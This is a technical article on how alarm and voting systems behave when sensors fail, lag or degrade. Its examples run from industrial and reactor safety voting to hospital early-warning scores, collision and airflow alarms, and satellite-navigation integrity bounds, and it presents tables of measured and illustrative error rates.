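*Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* (Houtermans, 2026) describes a similar sequence for industrial plants with systems built to IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The system detects the fault, isolates the faulty channel and continues on a reduced voting rule, such as one-of-two in place of two-of-three. The design must also include a transition to a safe state, such as a shutdown.

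Whether a plant keeps running or shuts down after a sensor fails affects which reliability figures apply. IEC 61508 gives a formula for how often a two-of-three system fails dangerously. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) points out that the formula assumes the system puts the equipment into a safe state as soon as it detects a dangerous failure. A plant that keeps running on two sensors while it waits for a repair does not meet that assumption, so it needs a separate calculation.

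Counting failed channels as alarming works well when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Reactor protection systems do this automatically when a channel loses power, because the channels need current to prevent a trip. An airliner in flight has no safe state equivalent to a shutdown. If its stall warning counted a failed vane as alarming, the control column might shake for the rest of the flight, as it did on Lion Air Flight 610.

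### Sensors that fail together

The binomial formula assumes that sensor errors are independent. Suppose instead that the sensors in the example share a data link. Each still misses 10% of hazards and gives false indications 1% of the time, but half of those errors now come from the link and affect every sensor at once.

| Rule | Missed, independent | Missed, shared link | False, independent | False, shared link |
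|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-of-two | 1% | 5.3% | 1.99% | 1.50% |
| Two-of-two | 19% | 14.7% | 0.01% | 0.50% |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.03% | 0.51% |

Every figure has moved towards a single sensor's rates of 10% for missed alerts and 1% for false alerts. The two-of-three rule now produces twice as many missed alerts and 17 times as many false ones. Even a one-of-three rule, which would miss only 0.1% of hazards with independent sensors, misses at least 5% because the link alone causes that many misses.

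The same fault can also create a hazard and disable the warning for it. *What Is Real RRF for 3 Sensors w Mid Value Select* (2021) examines a design in which three sensors feed both a plant's ordinary controls and a two-of-three shutdown vote. The controls act on the middle reading. If two level sensors in a tank stick low, the middle reading is low, so the controls keep filling the tank. Only one sensor can still read high, so the vote cannot trigger a shutdown. The usual calculation treats the shutdown as independent of the failure it protects against. The paper instead uses a Markov analysis, which models the possible sequences of sensor failures and repairs and determines at each step whether the remaining sensors could still detect the hazard.

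The NRC deals with the same problem by adding a channel. It generally considers two-of-three voting sufficient for measurements that only the protection system uses. If a measurement also drives a control system, as reactor coolant pressure does at some plants, the NRC generally calls for two-of-four. Then, even if one failed sensor upsets the controls and removes a protection vote, and a second channel also fails, the remaining two channels can still provide the two votes needed.

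Faults in shared electronics can stop voting from working as intended even when the sensors are sound. Reliabilityweb's *Why a single safety controller failure triggered a gas turbine trip* describes a turbine with three safety controllers on a two-of-three rule, which should tolerate the loss of any one. An internal fault in one controller gradually upset its synchronisation with the others, and the safety system shut the turbine down. The shutdown was safe and was the system's designed response, but two-of-three voting is meant to prevent a single fault from causing one.

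*Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems* (2020) observes that engineers usually assume identical sensors with equal votes, although mixing different sensors may greatly increase confidence. The paper also suggests giving more weight to sensors close to what they measure.

Equal votes are especially misleading when each sensor covers a different place. The power in a reactor core can tilt towards one side, and detectors around the core show differences in power between its quadrants. According to the NRC's *AP1000 STS*, which covers a newer Westinghouse design, if one channel failed, the remaining channels would probably still detect a large tilt but could miss small tilts in some quadrants. The NRC therefore requires a check with detectors inside the core every 12 hours when the reactor is at 75% power or more and its continuous core monitoring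 is unavailable.

That continuous monitoring system has minimum requirements for both the number and location of its inputs. After the first measurement of a fuel cycle, at least 40% of the detector segments in the core must supply data, including six in the upper half and six in the lower half of every quadrant. Without the quadrant requirement, the system could meet the 40% threshold with a whole quadrant unmonitored. If the inputs fall below the minimum, an alarm indicates that the system may no longer be monitoring the core, which is a working example of an "unable to tell" message.

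### When the votes are old

A voting rule can also fail because its evidence is out of date. If an alert needs several sensors to agree, it has to wait for the slowest of those it needs. *Decision Age* calls the age of the oldest observation in that set the decision age, and derives it for k-of-n rules. If *n* independent sensors each report every *P* seconds with a delay of *d* seconds, the average decision age is

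d + P × k/(n + 1)

Requiring more sensors to agree reduces false alerts but makes the evidence older. If six sensors each report every seven seconds with a one-second delay, the evidence would be two seconds old on average under a one-of-six rule and six seconds old under a five-of-six rule.

The paper applies this to a simulated harbour with six unequal sensors and a five-of-six rule. The threat is a boat travelling at about 30 knots. It covers 100 metres in 6.49 seconds, so evidence older than that is too old to act on. The last column of the table follows from the reporting period and the delay.

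| Source | Reports every | Delay | Share of time older than 6.49 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | 1.5 s | 0.30 s | 0% |
| Infrared camera | 1.7 s | 0.35 s | 0% |
| Underwater microphones | 2.3 s | 0.40 s | 0% |
| Radar | 3.7 s | 0.50 s | 0% |
| Drone | 8.3 s | 0.80 s | 31% |
| Ship transponders | 10.0 s | 1.00 s | 45% |

When everything is working, the four fast sources are always recent enough, and the fifth vote comes from the drone or the transponders, whichever is fresher. The evidence is too old only when both the drone and transponder data are too old, which happens 0.31 × 0.45 = 14% of the time. The average decision age is 4.2 seconds.

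Losing the daylight camera raises the average to 7.1 seconds and makes the evidence too old 62% of the time. The rule still requires five votes and only five sources remain, so the system has to wait for both slow ones, the drone and the transponders. Both are recent enough only 0.69 × 0.55 = 38% of the time. Losing the transponders has a smaller effect. The average is then 5.2 seconds and the evidence is too old 31% of the time, because the four fast sources remain and only the drone can make the evidence too old.

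A camera is valuable because its vote lets the rule ignore the slower of the two slow sources. This is easy to miss when every sensor is working, because the two cameras together determine the decision age in only 2.1% of decisions, while the drone alone determines it in 42%. An engineer choosing a sensor to remove might therefore pick a camera.

Resetting *k* would reverse most of these losses. If the harbour switched to four-of-five after losing the camera, the evidence would again be too old only when both slow sources were out of date, which happens 14% of the time. With the illustrative probabilities of 0.9 for detection and 0.01 for a false alert, five-of-six detects 89% of hazards, five-of-five 59%, and four-of-five 92%. Four-of-five would give about 80 times as many false alerts as the original rule, but their probability would still be only about five in 100 million if the sensors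 were independent.

*Decision Age* also simulates a drone link that works only 70% of the time, with outages averaging eight seconds. The average decision age rises only from 4.21 to 4.81 seconds, well below the limit, but the share of decisions based on evidence that is too old rises from 14% to 24%. The average changes little because the outages leave many decisions unaffected. For example, nine decisions based on four-second-old evidence and one based on twelve-second-old evidence also average 4.8 seconds, although the boat could have travelled 185 metres in those twelve seconds. The paper therefore recommends limiting how often the evidence may be too old instead of limiting its average age.

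These figures come entirely from simulation. Four of the six reporting periods are design choices with no public specification, and the model excludes sensors that share a link, whose delays would tend to coincide. But the ordering of the two losses follows from having four fast sources, two slow ones and a rule that needs five, so it does not depend on the exact values.

A voter can also limit the age of its own output. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (2025) specifies a control-system voter that sends each measurement with a validity status and the number of cycles since the measurement was last updated. While the status is valid, that number must stay below a set persistence limit. With a limit of four cycles, a valid reading is at most three cycles old.

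## Measured alert performance with missing or degraded inputs

A voting rule can still count the remaining votes when a sensor is missing. Many alerting algorithms instead calculate a score from the sensor readings, which requires a substitute for any missing reading. The designer's choice of substitute can determine whether an alert sounds.

### Filling the gap in a hospital score

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. As *Self-adaptative Early Warning Scoring System for Smart Hospital* explains, each vital sign gets 0 to 3 points for how far it is from normal, and a higher total means a sicker patient. Britain's National Health Service introduced its National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent response.

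Suppose a patient has a NEWS2 score of 7, with 3 points for taking 25 breaths a minute, 2 for an oxygen saturation of 93% and 2 for a pulse of 115. If the breathing sensor comes loose and the software scores the missing rate as normal, the total falls to 4 and the urgent alert disappears, although the patient is no better. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* notes that NEWS2 doesn't account for trends, so the score can't distinguish this fall from a recovery.

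Other ways of filling the gap give different totals.

| Treatment of the missing breathing rate | Rate used | Points | Total | Urgent alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None missing | 25 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Substitute a normal value | 16 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Hold the last value, measured before the patient got worse | 18 | 0 | 4 | No |
| Hold the last value, measured afterwards | 24 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Estimate from other signs | 20 | 0 | 4 | No |
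| Estimate from other signs, one breath higher | 21 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Average the points of the other six items | None | 0.67 | 4.67 | No |

Holding the last value works while that value is recent, but a patient who deteriorates after the sensor fails keeps a healthy score. An estimate from other vital signs can reflect that deterioration, but it has to be accurate near the boundaries between scores, where an error of one breath a minute determines whether the system alerts. Averaging assumes that the missing sign is about as abnormal as the others, but here it was the most abnormal.

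Some methods of filling gaps in research records do not suit a live alarm. *A machine learning model for predicting deterioration of COVID-19 inpatients* used linear interpolation, and regression on other variables where interpolation was impossible. Linear interpolation needs the measurements on both sides of a gap, and a live alarm does not yet have the later one.

The designer of a learned model can also delete inputs from some of the training examples, so that the model learns to assess a patient from the remaining inputs. The model may still perform badly on combinations of missing inputs that were not in the training examples.

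The software could also leave the gap unfilled and calculate the range of possible totals. A breathing rate can score from 0 to 3, so this patient's total lies between 4 and 7. Because that range includes both sides of the threshold, the correct message is "unable to tell". If the other signs already added up to 5, the alert would stand whatever the breathing rate. If they added up to 1, the total could not reach 5. (NEWS2 also asks for an urgent review when any single sign scores 3, and a missing sign can always hide one of those.)

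*Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* describes a way to test methods for filling gaps in sensor data. The researchers removed parts of recordings from wearable sensors, filled the gaps, and compared the points for each vital sign over a two-hour window with the points from the original recording. This comparison is more useful than an average error in breaths per minute because the points trigger the alert.

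### Missing data in patient-deterioration models

Published accuracy figures for these scores often come from complete data. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* tested NEWS and NEWS2 as predictors of death in hospital. Like earlier NEWS studies, its main analysis included only observation sets with every vital sign present. One of its two recording systems allowed staff to save incomplete sets, and a separate analysis included these, using estimates for the missing values.

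*Preserving Informative Presence* tested how a learned model called VC-MAES performs with missing data, using records of 6,039 patient encounters at a South Korean hospital. VC-MAES predicts death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care up to six hours ahead. It normally fills a gap with the patient's last recorded value, or with a normal value if none was recorded. The researchers measured the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that precedes deterioration than to one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

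| Data and gap-filling method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All available variables, usual method | 0.918 |
| Vital signs and age only, usual method | 0.896 |
| Gaps filled with random values near the average | 0.885 |
| Gaps filled with estimates from other variables | 0.827 |
| NEWS, for comparison | 0.797 |

The model's performance fell only slightly when it lost every laboratory result and other clinical variable, and fell most with the most elaborate method of filling in missing values. The likely reason, as the title suggests, is that doctors tend to order a test when something worries them, so a missing result is mild evidence that the patient seemed well. Replacing the missing result with a normal value preserves this evidence, which an estimate can erase.

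A loose sensor offers no such reassurance, so the result does not justify scoring a lost breathing rate as normal. The experiment also did not remove the vital signs themselves. The AUROC can fail to reflect how missing data affects alerts, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. If a failed sensor took three points off every patient's score, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but patients who had scored 5, 6 or 7 would no longer reach the threshold of 5.

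### Removing pressure sensors from an airflow alarm

*InletScope*, the alarm for engine-inlet airflow, averages hazard probabilities over the available pressure sensors. Its threshold stayed fixed in tests that removed sensors. The model was trained on one sensor at a time, an extreme form of training with inputs removed, so it accepts any set of sensors without retraining. The data came from seven wind-tunnel runs at 2.9 times the speed of sound, each with one breakdown of the airflow. Three runs were used for training, one for setting the threshold and three for testing.

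The detector judges the last 50 milliseconds of pressure data 100 times a second. Its score, F1, combines correct detections with both kinds of error over these short windows:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false detections + misses)

A perfect detector scores 1. In two of the test runs, a moving splitter redirected the airflow, slowly in one and quickly in the other. The ranges below leave out the best and worst tenth of the sensor sets the developers tried.

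| Test run | All sensors | One sensor | Eight sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow splitter | 0.834 | 0.501–0.932 | 0.815–0.855 |
| Fast splitter | 0.882 | 0.552–0.921 | 0.869–0.898 |

Eight sensors performed about as well as the full sets of 19 and 17. Which sensors remained made little difference with eight but a large difference with one.

Performance also depended on where the sensors were. In the splitter runs, sensors on the inlet's compression side scored 0.436 and 0.497 by themselves, while those in the high-speed channel scored 0.849 and 0.890, slightly more than the full sets. In the third test run, where throttling downstream caused the breakdown, the compression side scored 0.993, the best of any region. Pressure on that side tripled when the airflow broke down in that run, but it hardly changed in the slow splitter run. The number of working sensors would therefore be a poor guide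 to what the alarm can still detect.

When sensor probabilities are averaged and compared with a fixed threshold, losing sensors also changes how many must agree to raise an alarm. One trained version of the detector had a threshold of 0.25, so if each sensor gave a probability of either 0 or 1, an alarm would need 7 of 27 sensors, 2 of 8 or 1 of 4. With four left, a single faulty sensor could set off the alarm. The experiment did not test this, because the remaining sensors were all healthy. Even so, using four sensors spread around the inlet raised the average number of false-alarm episodes from 2.3 to 3.0 in the slow run and from 2.0 to 3.7 in the fast run, while F1 rose slightly.

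The F1 score also did not show when the alarms came on. In every test run with all sensors working, the detection alarm was already on before the airflow broke down, so it gave no new signal when the breakdown happened. In the slow splitter run, it was on for half the record, although the breakdown affected only about 36% of the windows.

The developers trained a second model three times, from different random starting points, to predict a breakdown within the next half second. With all sensors, it gave timely new warnings only in the fast splitter run, 394, 204 and 204 milliseconds ahead. In that run, the compression-side sensors had the highest regional F1, 0.789, but only one of the three trained versions gave a valid warning. The other two regions had lower F1 scores, 0.550 and 0.662, but all three versions gave valid warnings about 200 milliseconds ahead. An alarm raises F1 for every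 hazardous window in which it is on, even if it came on too early to still draw attention.

The test covers only three breakdowns, one per run, and the developers had already inspected those records in exploratory work. Repeated training and different sets of sensors show how the model varies, but they add no new events. Even perfect detection of three independent events would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%, because an alarm with that miss rate would still detect all three 5% of the time. The false-alarm rates are just as uncertain. In the fast run, the prediction model had only 0.28 seconds of normal operation, so a single false episode produced a rate of 216 a minute.

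### Late and inaccurate data in collision alarms

A small delay can reduce alert performance more than an occasional missing reading. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) simulated a one-tenth-scale car driving through crossing traffic. Its controller repeatedly solved an optimisation problem to find a path clear of the other vehicles. One alarm used a by-product of that calculation, the "dual stress", which measures how much control effort the car needs to stay clear. If the solver failed, the alarm held the last valid value. A competing alarm combined 15 detectors based on quantities such as predicted clearance and time to collision.

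The researchers set the thresholds on 500 scenarios, allowing false alarms in at most 10% of the clearly safe ones, and kept them fixed for 2,000 new scenarios. They counted an alarm only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. With good data, the stress alarm warned in time of 213 of the 309 preventable collisions, and the distance-based alarm warned in time of 146. In the 85 cases that only the stress alarm caught, braking at the alarm prevented 82 collisions.

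They then degraded the data without changing the thresholds.

| Fault | Preventable collisions | Caught in time only by the stress alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 85 (27.5%) |
| 5% chance of losing each measurement | 334 | 88 (26.3%) |
| Noise | 289 | 74 (25.6%) |
| 50-millisecond delay | 578 | 147 (25.4%) |
| 100-millisecond delay | 969 | 192 (19.8%) |
| 100-millisecond delay, noise and lost measurements | 1,066 | 181 (17.0%) |

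Losing 5% of the measurements made little difference, but a delay of 100 milliseconds tripled the number of preventable collisions. At its nominal speed of 3 metres a second, the car travels 30 centimetres in that time, more than half its length.

The delay made preventable collisions more common, so a silent alarm is weaker evidence of safety even if the alarm performs as before. If the stress alarm still missed 31% of preventable collisions and gave false alarms in 10% of other scenarios, then by Bayes' rule the chance of a preventable collision when the alarm is silent would rise from about 6% to nearly 25%.

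The distance-based alarm became a more valuable backup as the data got worse. It alone caught 18 collisions with good data, 169 with the longer delay and 308 with all three faults. Chahine and colleagues do not report false alarms under each fault, so the effect on the balance between missed and false alerts is unknown.

Aircraft alarms can also turn on and off repeatedly when position data are poor. Jones, Chartrand and colleagues (2012), in *Airport Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithm Evaluation*, simulated an aircraft landing at Chicago O'Hare while another taxied across the runway. They varied the accuracy of the positions the aircraft broadcast to each other. The table gives percentages of simulation runs for the landing aircraft.

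| Position error, 95% bound | More than one warning | Missed warning | Unnecessary manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.6 m | 15.74% | 5.97% | 10.8% |
| 30 m | 3.53% | 1.64% | 2.8% |
| 10 m | 1.14% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 3 m | 0.50% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The least accurate level matched the American minimum requirement for such broadcasts. A warning counted as missed if the same algorithm would have given it at that moment with perfect positions, and a manoeuvre counted as unnecessary if perfect positions would not have prompted it. The evidence is strongest for flicker, because the differences in missed warnings and unnecessary manoeuvres were not statistically significant. Even with perfect positions, two alerts did not appear because the aircraft had moved slightly while the message was in transit. A companion NASA study of two algorithms, also titled *Airport Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution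 Algorithm Evaluation*, also found that flicker, missed alerts and false alerts generally increased as accuracy fell.

A system can reduce some of these errors if it has an estimate of how inaccurate its data are. Theunissen, in *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation for Detect and Avoid Systems*, tested an alerting function for remotely piloted aircraft on 302 simulated encounters that required an alert and 84 that did not. One version used positions that the other aircraft broadcast (ADS-B). Another used less accurate data, the timing and direction of replies to radio interrogations (Mode C).

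| Data and alerting method | Late or missed | Early | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B, narrow threshold | 11.9% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, wide threshold | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B, allowing for uncertainty | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Mode C, narrow threshold | 10.6% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Mode C, wide threshold | 5.3% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Mode C, allowing for uncertainty | 4.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

Widening the threshold led to fewer late alerts but more early ones and, with Mode C, more false ones. The version that allowed for uncertainty repeated the calculation with several positions and speeds within the likely error. To prevent flicker, it started an alert only after several positive results and kept it on briefly after the results turned negative. It did better than the wide threshold because it used additional information about the size of the error.

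These gains may be smaller in practice because Theunissen used the same test encounters to configure and evaluate the function. Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, compared a related algorithm with and without its allowance for uncertainty and found similar collision risks. They used only ADS-B data in that comparison, so the allowance might matter more with a less accurate sensor.

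Serres and colleagues also tested delays and interruptions in a million simulated encounters near airports. Increasing the system's combined delay from four seconds to five raised the risk of a near-collision by about 60%. When the radio link between pilot and aircraft dropped out just as an alert called for a manoeuvre, gaps of up to five seconds had little effect, perhaps because they overlapped with the pilot's reaction time, but gaps longer than ten seconds raised the risk sharply. The aircraft could still track other traffic during these gaps, so the results show the effect of a late response but not of losing the traffic data.

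### Using sound when a camera cannot see

Adding a different kind of sensor can recover information that gap-filling methods cannot. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, used 56 microphones on a car to detect vehicles approaching blind junctions, where buildings hide them from cameras and radar. They tested their alarm on 42 recordings with a hidden vehicle and 41 without one, all made while the car with the microphones stood still.

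If the microphones pick up what sounds like a vehicle but the camera shows none, the vehicle may be hidden, the camera may have missed it, or the sound may have come from something else. The algorithm weighs these explanations using the camera's measured miss rate. With a clear picture, the camera's detector missed 4% of vehicles straight ahead, so an empty picture is good evidence that the vehicle is hidden. Under the heaviest artificial noise, it missed 97%, so an empty picture provides almost no evidence.

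| Alarm | Hidden vehicles detected | Average lead time before the vehicle came into view | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier acoustic method | 100% | 2.29 s | 350 |
| Earlier method, with a sustained signal required | 88% | 1.88 s | 185 |
| Xu and Sankar, strict threshold | 88% | 1.69 s | 107 |
| Xu and Sankar, looser threshold | 93% | 2.15 s | 262 |

A camera alone detected none of the vehicles before they came into view. Once the vehicles were in view, the researchers blurred the picture, darkened it or added noise. The combined system's coverage of the hazard stayed above 87%, while the camera's fell to 3% in the worst case.

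At 107 false alarms an hour, a driver would get one about every 34 seconds, which is far too often for practical use. The rate is uncertain because it comes from about six minutes of hazard-free sound, so each false alarm adds nearly ten to the hourly rate. The 95% interval is 19 to 214 false alarms an hour.

The alarm's performance also depended heavily on test conditions. In recordings from a moving car, detection with the strict threshold fell to 29%. When the researchers retrained the sound classifier without data from the test junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. Xu and Sankar note that heavy rain could dirty the camera lens and drown out traffic noise at the same time, a common-cause failure that would weaken both sensors when the driver most needed them.

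### A test protocol for missing inputs

A developer could find many of these weaknesses before installing an alarm by degrading its inputs deliberately:

1. Set the thresholds with every input working, using data kept apart from the test, and then leave them fixed.
2. Remove each input in turn, and fill the gap as the installed system would.
3. Remove combinations of inputs that could plausibly fail together.
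4. Repeat the tests with inputs that are late, stuck, drifting, biased or noisy.
5. For each condition, record the share of hazards detected, the lead time, the false alerts per hour and how often each alert switches on and off.

Testing every combination is usually impossible. A set of 27 sensors contains 2.2 million different groups of eight, and the InletScope developers tried 20 of them in each run. Testers can narrow the choice by looking for sensors that a single cause could disable together. In the hospital example, one finger clip might measure both oxygen saturation and pulse. If it slipped off and the software scored both as normal, the patient's total would fall from 7 to 3. Sensors that share a cable, a power supply or exposure to the same weather also belong in the same test.

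Choosing a new threshold for each failure would overstate the installed alarm's performance, unless the alarm system itself detects the failure and changes its threshold. A test of such a system has to include the detection step and its errors.

Lead time should run from a new alert to the last moment when someone could still act on it. Alerts that were already on before the hazard began to develop should be counted separately, because operators may no longer notice them. If the alarm waits for several sensors to agree, the test should also include the age of their readings.

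Test results for each condition can be used to estimate how much confidence remains after a failure, but only if the test is long enough. If a degraded alarm gives no false alerts in a test, the 95% upper limit on its hourly false-alert rate is about three divided by the number of hazard-free hours tested. Showing that it gives fewer than one false alert a day therefore takes at least 72 hazard-free hours. Showing that it misses fewer than 10% of hazards takes at least 29 independent hazards without a miss. These minimums apply separately to each combination of failed sensors.

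## Estimating the remaining confidence and deciding whether to continue

Tests with inputs removed show how an alarm performs in each degraded state. After a real failure, someone still has to decide whether the alarm is good enough to rely on. The decision depends on how much confidence remains, but engineers use "confidence" for three different quantities.

### Three quantities called confidence

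| Quantity | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | One case, judged from the inputs the model received | A 99% chance that this tank is not overfilling |
| Error rate | The long-run performance of the alerting system with the inputs now available | With one sensor stuck silent, the alarm misses 19% of overfills |
| Bound on measurement error | How far a measurement could be from the true value | The level is within 5 cm of the reading, except once in 10 million readings |

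An alarm can do well on one of these and badly on another. A very accurate level gauge has a small error bound, but its alert still comes too late if the alarm level is too close to the brim. The terms can also be confusing. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* avoids the word "confidence" for a probability that some machine-learning texts call confidence, because readers from aircraft certification could misunderstand the word.

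### Why a score can stay high after an input is lost

If a failed sensor sends a plausible number, or the software fills a gap with a normal value, the model uses that number to calculate its score just as it would use any other reading.

Suppose a petrol tank is nearly full and has a 10% chance of overfilling. Each of its three sensors reads high in 90% of overfills and in 1% of other cases. A low reading is therefore about ten times as likely when the tank is not overfilling. Three independent low readings reduce the chance of an overfill from 10% to about 0.01%. A sensor that has stuck low provides no evidence, because it would give the same reading whether or not the tank was overfilling.

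| Sensors stuck low | Model score for "no overfill" | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| One | 99.99% | 99.89% |
| Two | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| All three | 99.99% | 90% |

With all three sensors stuck, the risk is nearly 900 times what the score implies.

A well-calibrated model can still be overconfident when a sensor fails. Calibration means that predictions made with a given confidence, such as 99%, prove right that often. If the developers checked this with working sensors, the result holds only for working sensors. Training with some inputs missing can teach a model to give less extreme scores when a value is marked as missing, but a stuck sensor sends no such marker.

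### A table of tested error rates

A more dependable method is to measure the error rates for each combination of working sensors in advance. When a sensor fails, the system looks up the row for the remaining sensors in a table of these rates. For the same tank, still with a 10% chance of overfilling, the table would look like this.

| Working sensors and rule | Missed overfills | False alerts | Chance of an overfill when the alarm is silent |
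|---|---|---|---|
| Three, any two must agree | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Two, either can alert | 1% | 1.99% | 0.1% |
| Two, both must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 2.1% |
| One | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |

If the depot accepts at most a 1% chance of an overfill when there is no alert, it can continue with two sensors as long as either can trigger an alert on its own. It cannot continue with a single sensor or with a rule that requires both sensors to trigger an alert.

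The system can only look up the right row if it has identified the failed sensors. The row for three working sensors should therefore include an allowance for faults that nobody has noticed. If one sensor is stuck silent and unnoticed during 2% of deliveries, the true miss rate in that row is 3.1%, not 2.8%. If the developers never tested a combination of sensors, the table has no row for it, and the system should report that it cannot estimate the miss rate.

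### How satellite navigation bounds an error

A navigation receiver can't measure its own position error, because it has no true position to compare with. For aircraft, it calculates a bound on the error instead. The process has four parts:

1. **Consistency test.** The receiver measures its distance from each satellite. Four distances are enough to calculate a position and correct the receiver's clock. A fifth lets the receiver test whether the distances agree, and a sixth can let it identify a faulty satellite and continue without it.
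2. **Protection level.** From the arrangement of the satellites and the expected size of the errors, the receiver calculates a distance that the position error will exceed only with a stated small probability.
3. **Alert limit.** The receiver compares the protection level with the largest error bound that the current operation allows. An approach to a runway has a much smaller limit than a flight across an ocean.
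4. **Time to alert.** If the position is no longer safe to use, the warning must reach the crew within a set time.

The receiver must withdraw the position whenever the protection level exceeds the alert limit, even if the actual error is tiny, because it cannot determine how small the error is. For example, with a protection level of 50 metres and an alert limit of 40 metres, it must withdraw a position that is off by only 5 metres.

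A simpler system with equal sensors shows how the bound grows as sensors fail. Suppose *n* sensors each measure the same distance with a random error whose standard deviation σ is 10 metres, and the computer averages their readings. If the errors are independent, the protection level is

K × σ / √n

The multiplier *K* depends on the acceptable risk. If errors are normally distributed, about one in 10 million is larger than 5.33 standard deviations, whether positive or negative. With *K* set to 5.33, four sensors give a bound of 26.7 metres, two give 37.7 and one gives 53.3. With an alert limit of 40 metres, the system could therefore continue on two sensors but not on one.

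This bound depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation and on the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent. If the true standard deviation were 12 metres instead of 10, errors with four sensors would exceed 26.7 metres about 90 times as often as intended. If half of the error variance came from a cause common to all four sensors, averaging would reduce only the other half, and the correct bound would be 42.1 metres, which is beyond the alert limit.

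### Adding an allowance for an undetected fault

So far the bound covers only random noise. A sensor might also have a constant error that is too small for the consistency test to detect but large enough to matter when combined with noise.

One way to allow for this is to leave out each sensor in turn and compare the average of the others with the full average. If the two differ by more than a threshold *T*, the computer reports a fault. If they don't, the full average must lie within *T* of an average that excludes the faulty sensor, whichever one that is. The second average contains only noise, so the bound becomes

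T + K′ × σ / √(n − 1)

Suppose the designer sets *T* so that noise alone triggers each comparison once in 100,000 checks. The second multiplier, *K′*, can be smaller than 5.33 because this bound matters only when a sensor is faulty. If a given sensor is faulty 1 time in 1,000, and noise exceeds the part of the bound allowed for it 1 time in 10,000, both happen together only 1 time in 10 million. The 1-in-10,000 noise rate gives a *K′* of 3.89.

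| Working sensors | Bound for noise only | Bound with one undetected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 26.7 m | 35.2 m |
| Three | 30.8 m | 45.5 m |
| Two | 37.7 m | 70.1 m |
| One | 53.3 m | No bound, because there is nothing to compare |

The allowance changes the decision. On noise alone, the system could lose two of its four sensors and stay within the 40-metre limit. With the allowance for a fault, it has to stop after losing one. (A full design would divide a single risk budget among all the possible faults, which would widen these bounds a little.)

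### Integrity and continuity

In navigation, integrity means that no dangerous error goes undetected, and continuity means that the system does not withdraw its service needlessly. The three-sensor case shows the trade-off between them. If the designer reduces *T* from 18 metres to 12.5, the bound falls to 40 metres and the system may continue. But noise then triggers each comparison about once in 450 checks instead of once in 100,000. At one independent check a minute, the system would report a false fault about ten times a day instead of once every three weeks.

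*Unmanned Aircraft System Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity* (Jamoom, 2016) applies the same two measures to an alerting system for unmanned aircraft, which need sensors and an algorithm to detect other traffic because they have no pilot on board. It defines integrity risk as the chance that the system fails to detect that another aircraft is about to come too close, and continuity risk as the chance of a false alert. The method calculates both from the estimated paths of the aircraft and the uncertainty in those estimates, so a regulator can start with an acceptable risk and calculate how accurate the sensors must be.

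Earlier studies mostly used a risk ratio, the failure rate with the system divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 0.1 could mean a fall from ten collisions to one or from 1,000 to 100. The ratio is useful for comparing two designs, but deciding whether to continue after a sensor failure requires knowing the absolute risk.

In the draft standard that Jamoom used, one limit for safe separation was a horizontal miss distance of 4,000 feet. Suppose a system predicts this distance with a normally distributed error and adds a margin to the limit so that it fails to flag only one in 1,000 aircraft that will pass at exactly 4,000 feet. Then a sensor degrades, which doubles the standard deviation of the error.

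| Standard deviation of the error | Alert below | Missed at 4,000 ft | False alert at 5,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ft | 4,618 ft | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 400 ft, threshold unchanged | 4,618 ft | 6.1% | 17% |
| 400 ft, threshold raised | 5,236 ft | 0.1% | 72% |

Raising the threshold restores integrity, but most aircraft that would pass safely at 5,000 feet now cause an alert.

Some errors don't grow or shrink with sensor noise. When two other aircraft are nearby, the system can assign a measurement to the wrong one, which produces a large error in the predicted path. Jamoom therefore calculates the risk of this mistake separately. The mistake corresponds to the undetected fault in the four-sensor example.

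### Losing an alert and missing one

A system that relies on a learned model can miss a hazard without any fault. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* sets requirements for an alert that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted part of an airport, marked by No Entry signs. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for a sign in each image. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images, which is a k-of-n rule applied to successive images from one camera. The alert must miss no more than one sign in 5,000.

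If the camera loses power, alerting stops, but a timeout can detect this and the crew can rely on their own lookout, which is the main protection in any case. If the network fails to detect the sign in seven or more images, the crew gets no alert even though nothing has broken. The only way to know how often this happens is to measure the network's error rate.

The paper requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10% of images. The binomial formula for voting sensors then gives the miss rate for the whole alert.

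| Images in which the network misses the sign | Signs for which no alert sounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 256 |
| 30% | 1 in 26 |

If rain on the lens doubled the miss rate per image from 10% to 20%, the alert would miss nearly 80 times as many signs. The network would still return an answer for every image, and the computer would still run normally.

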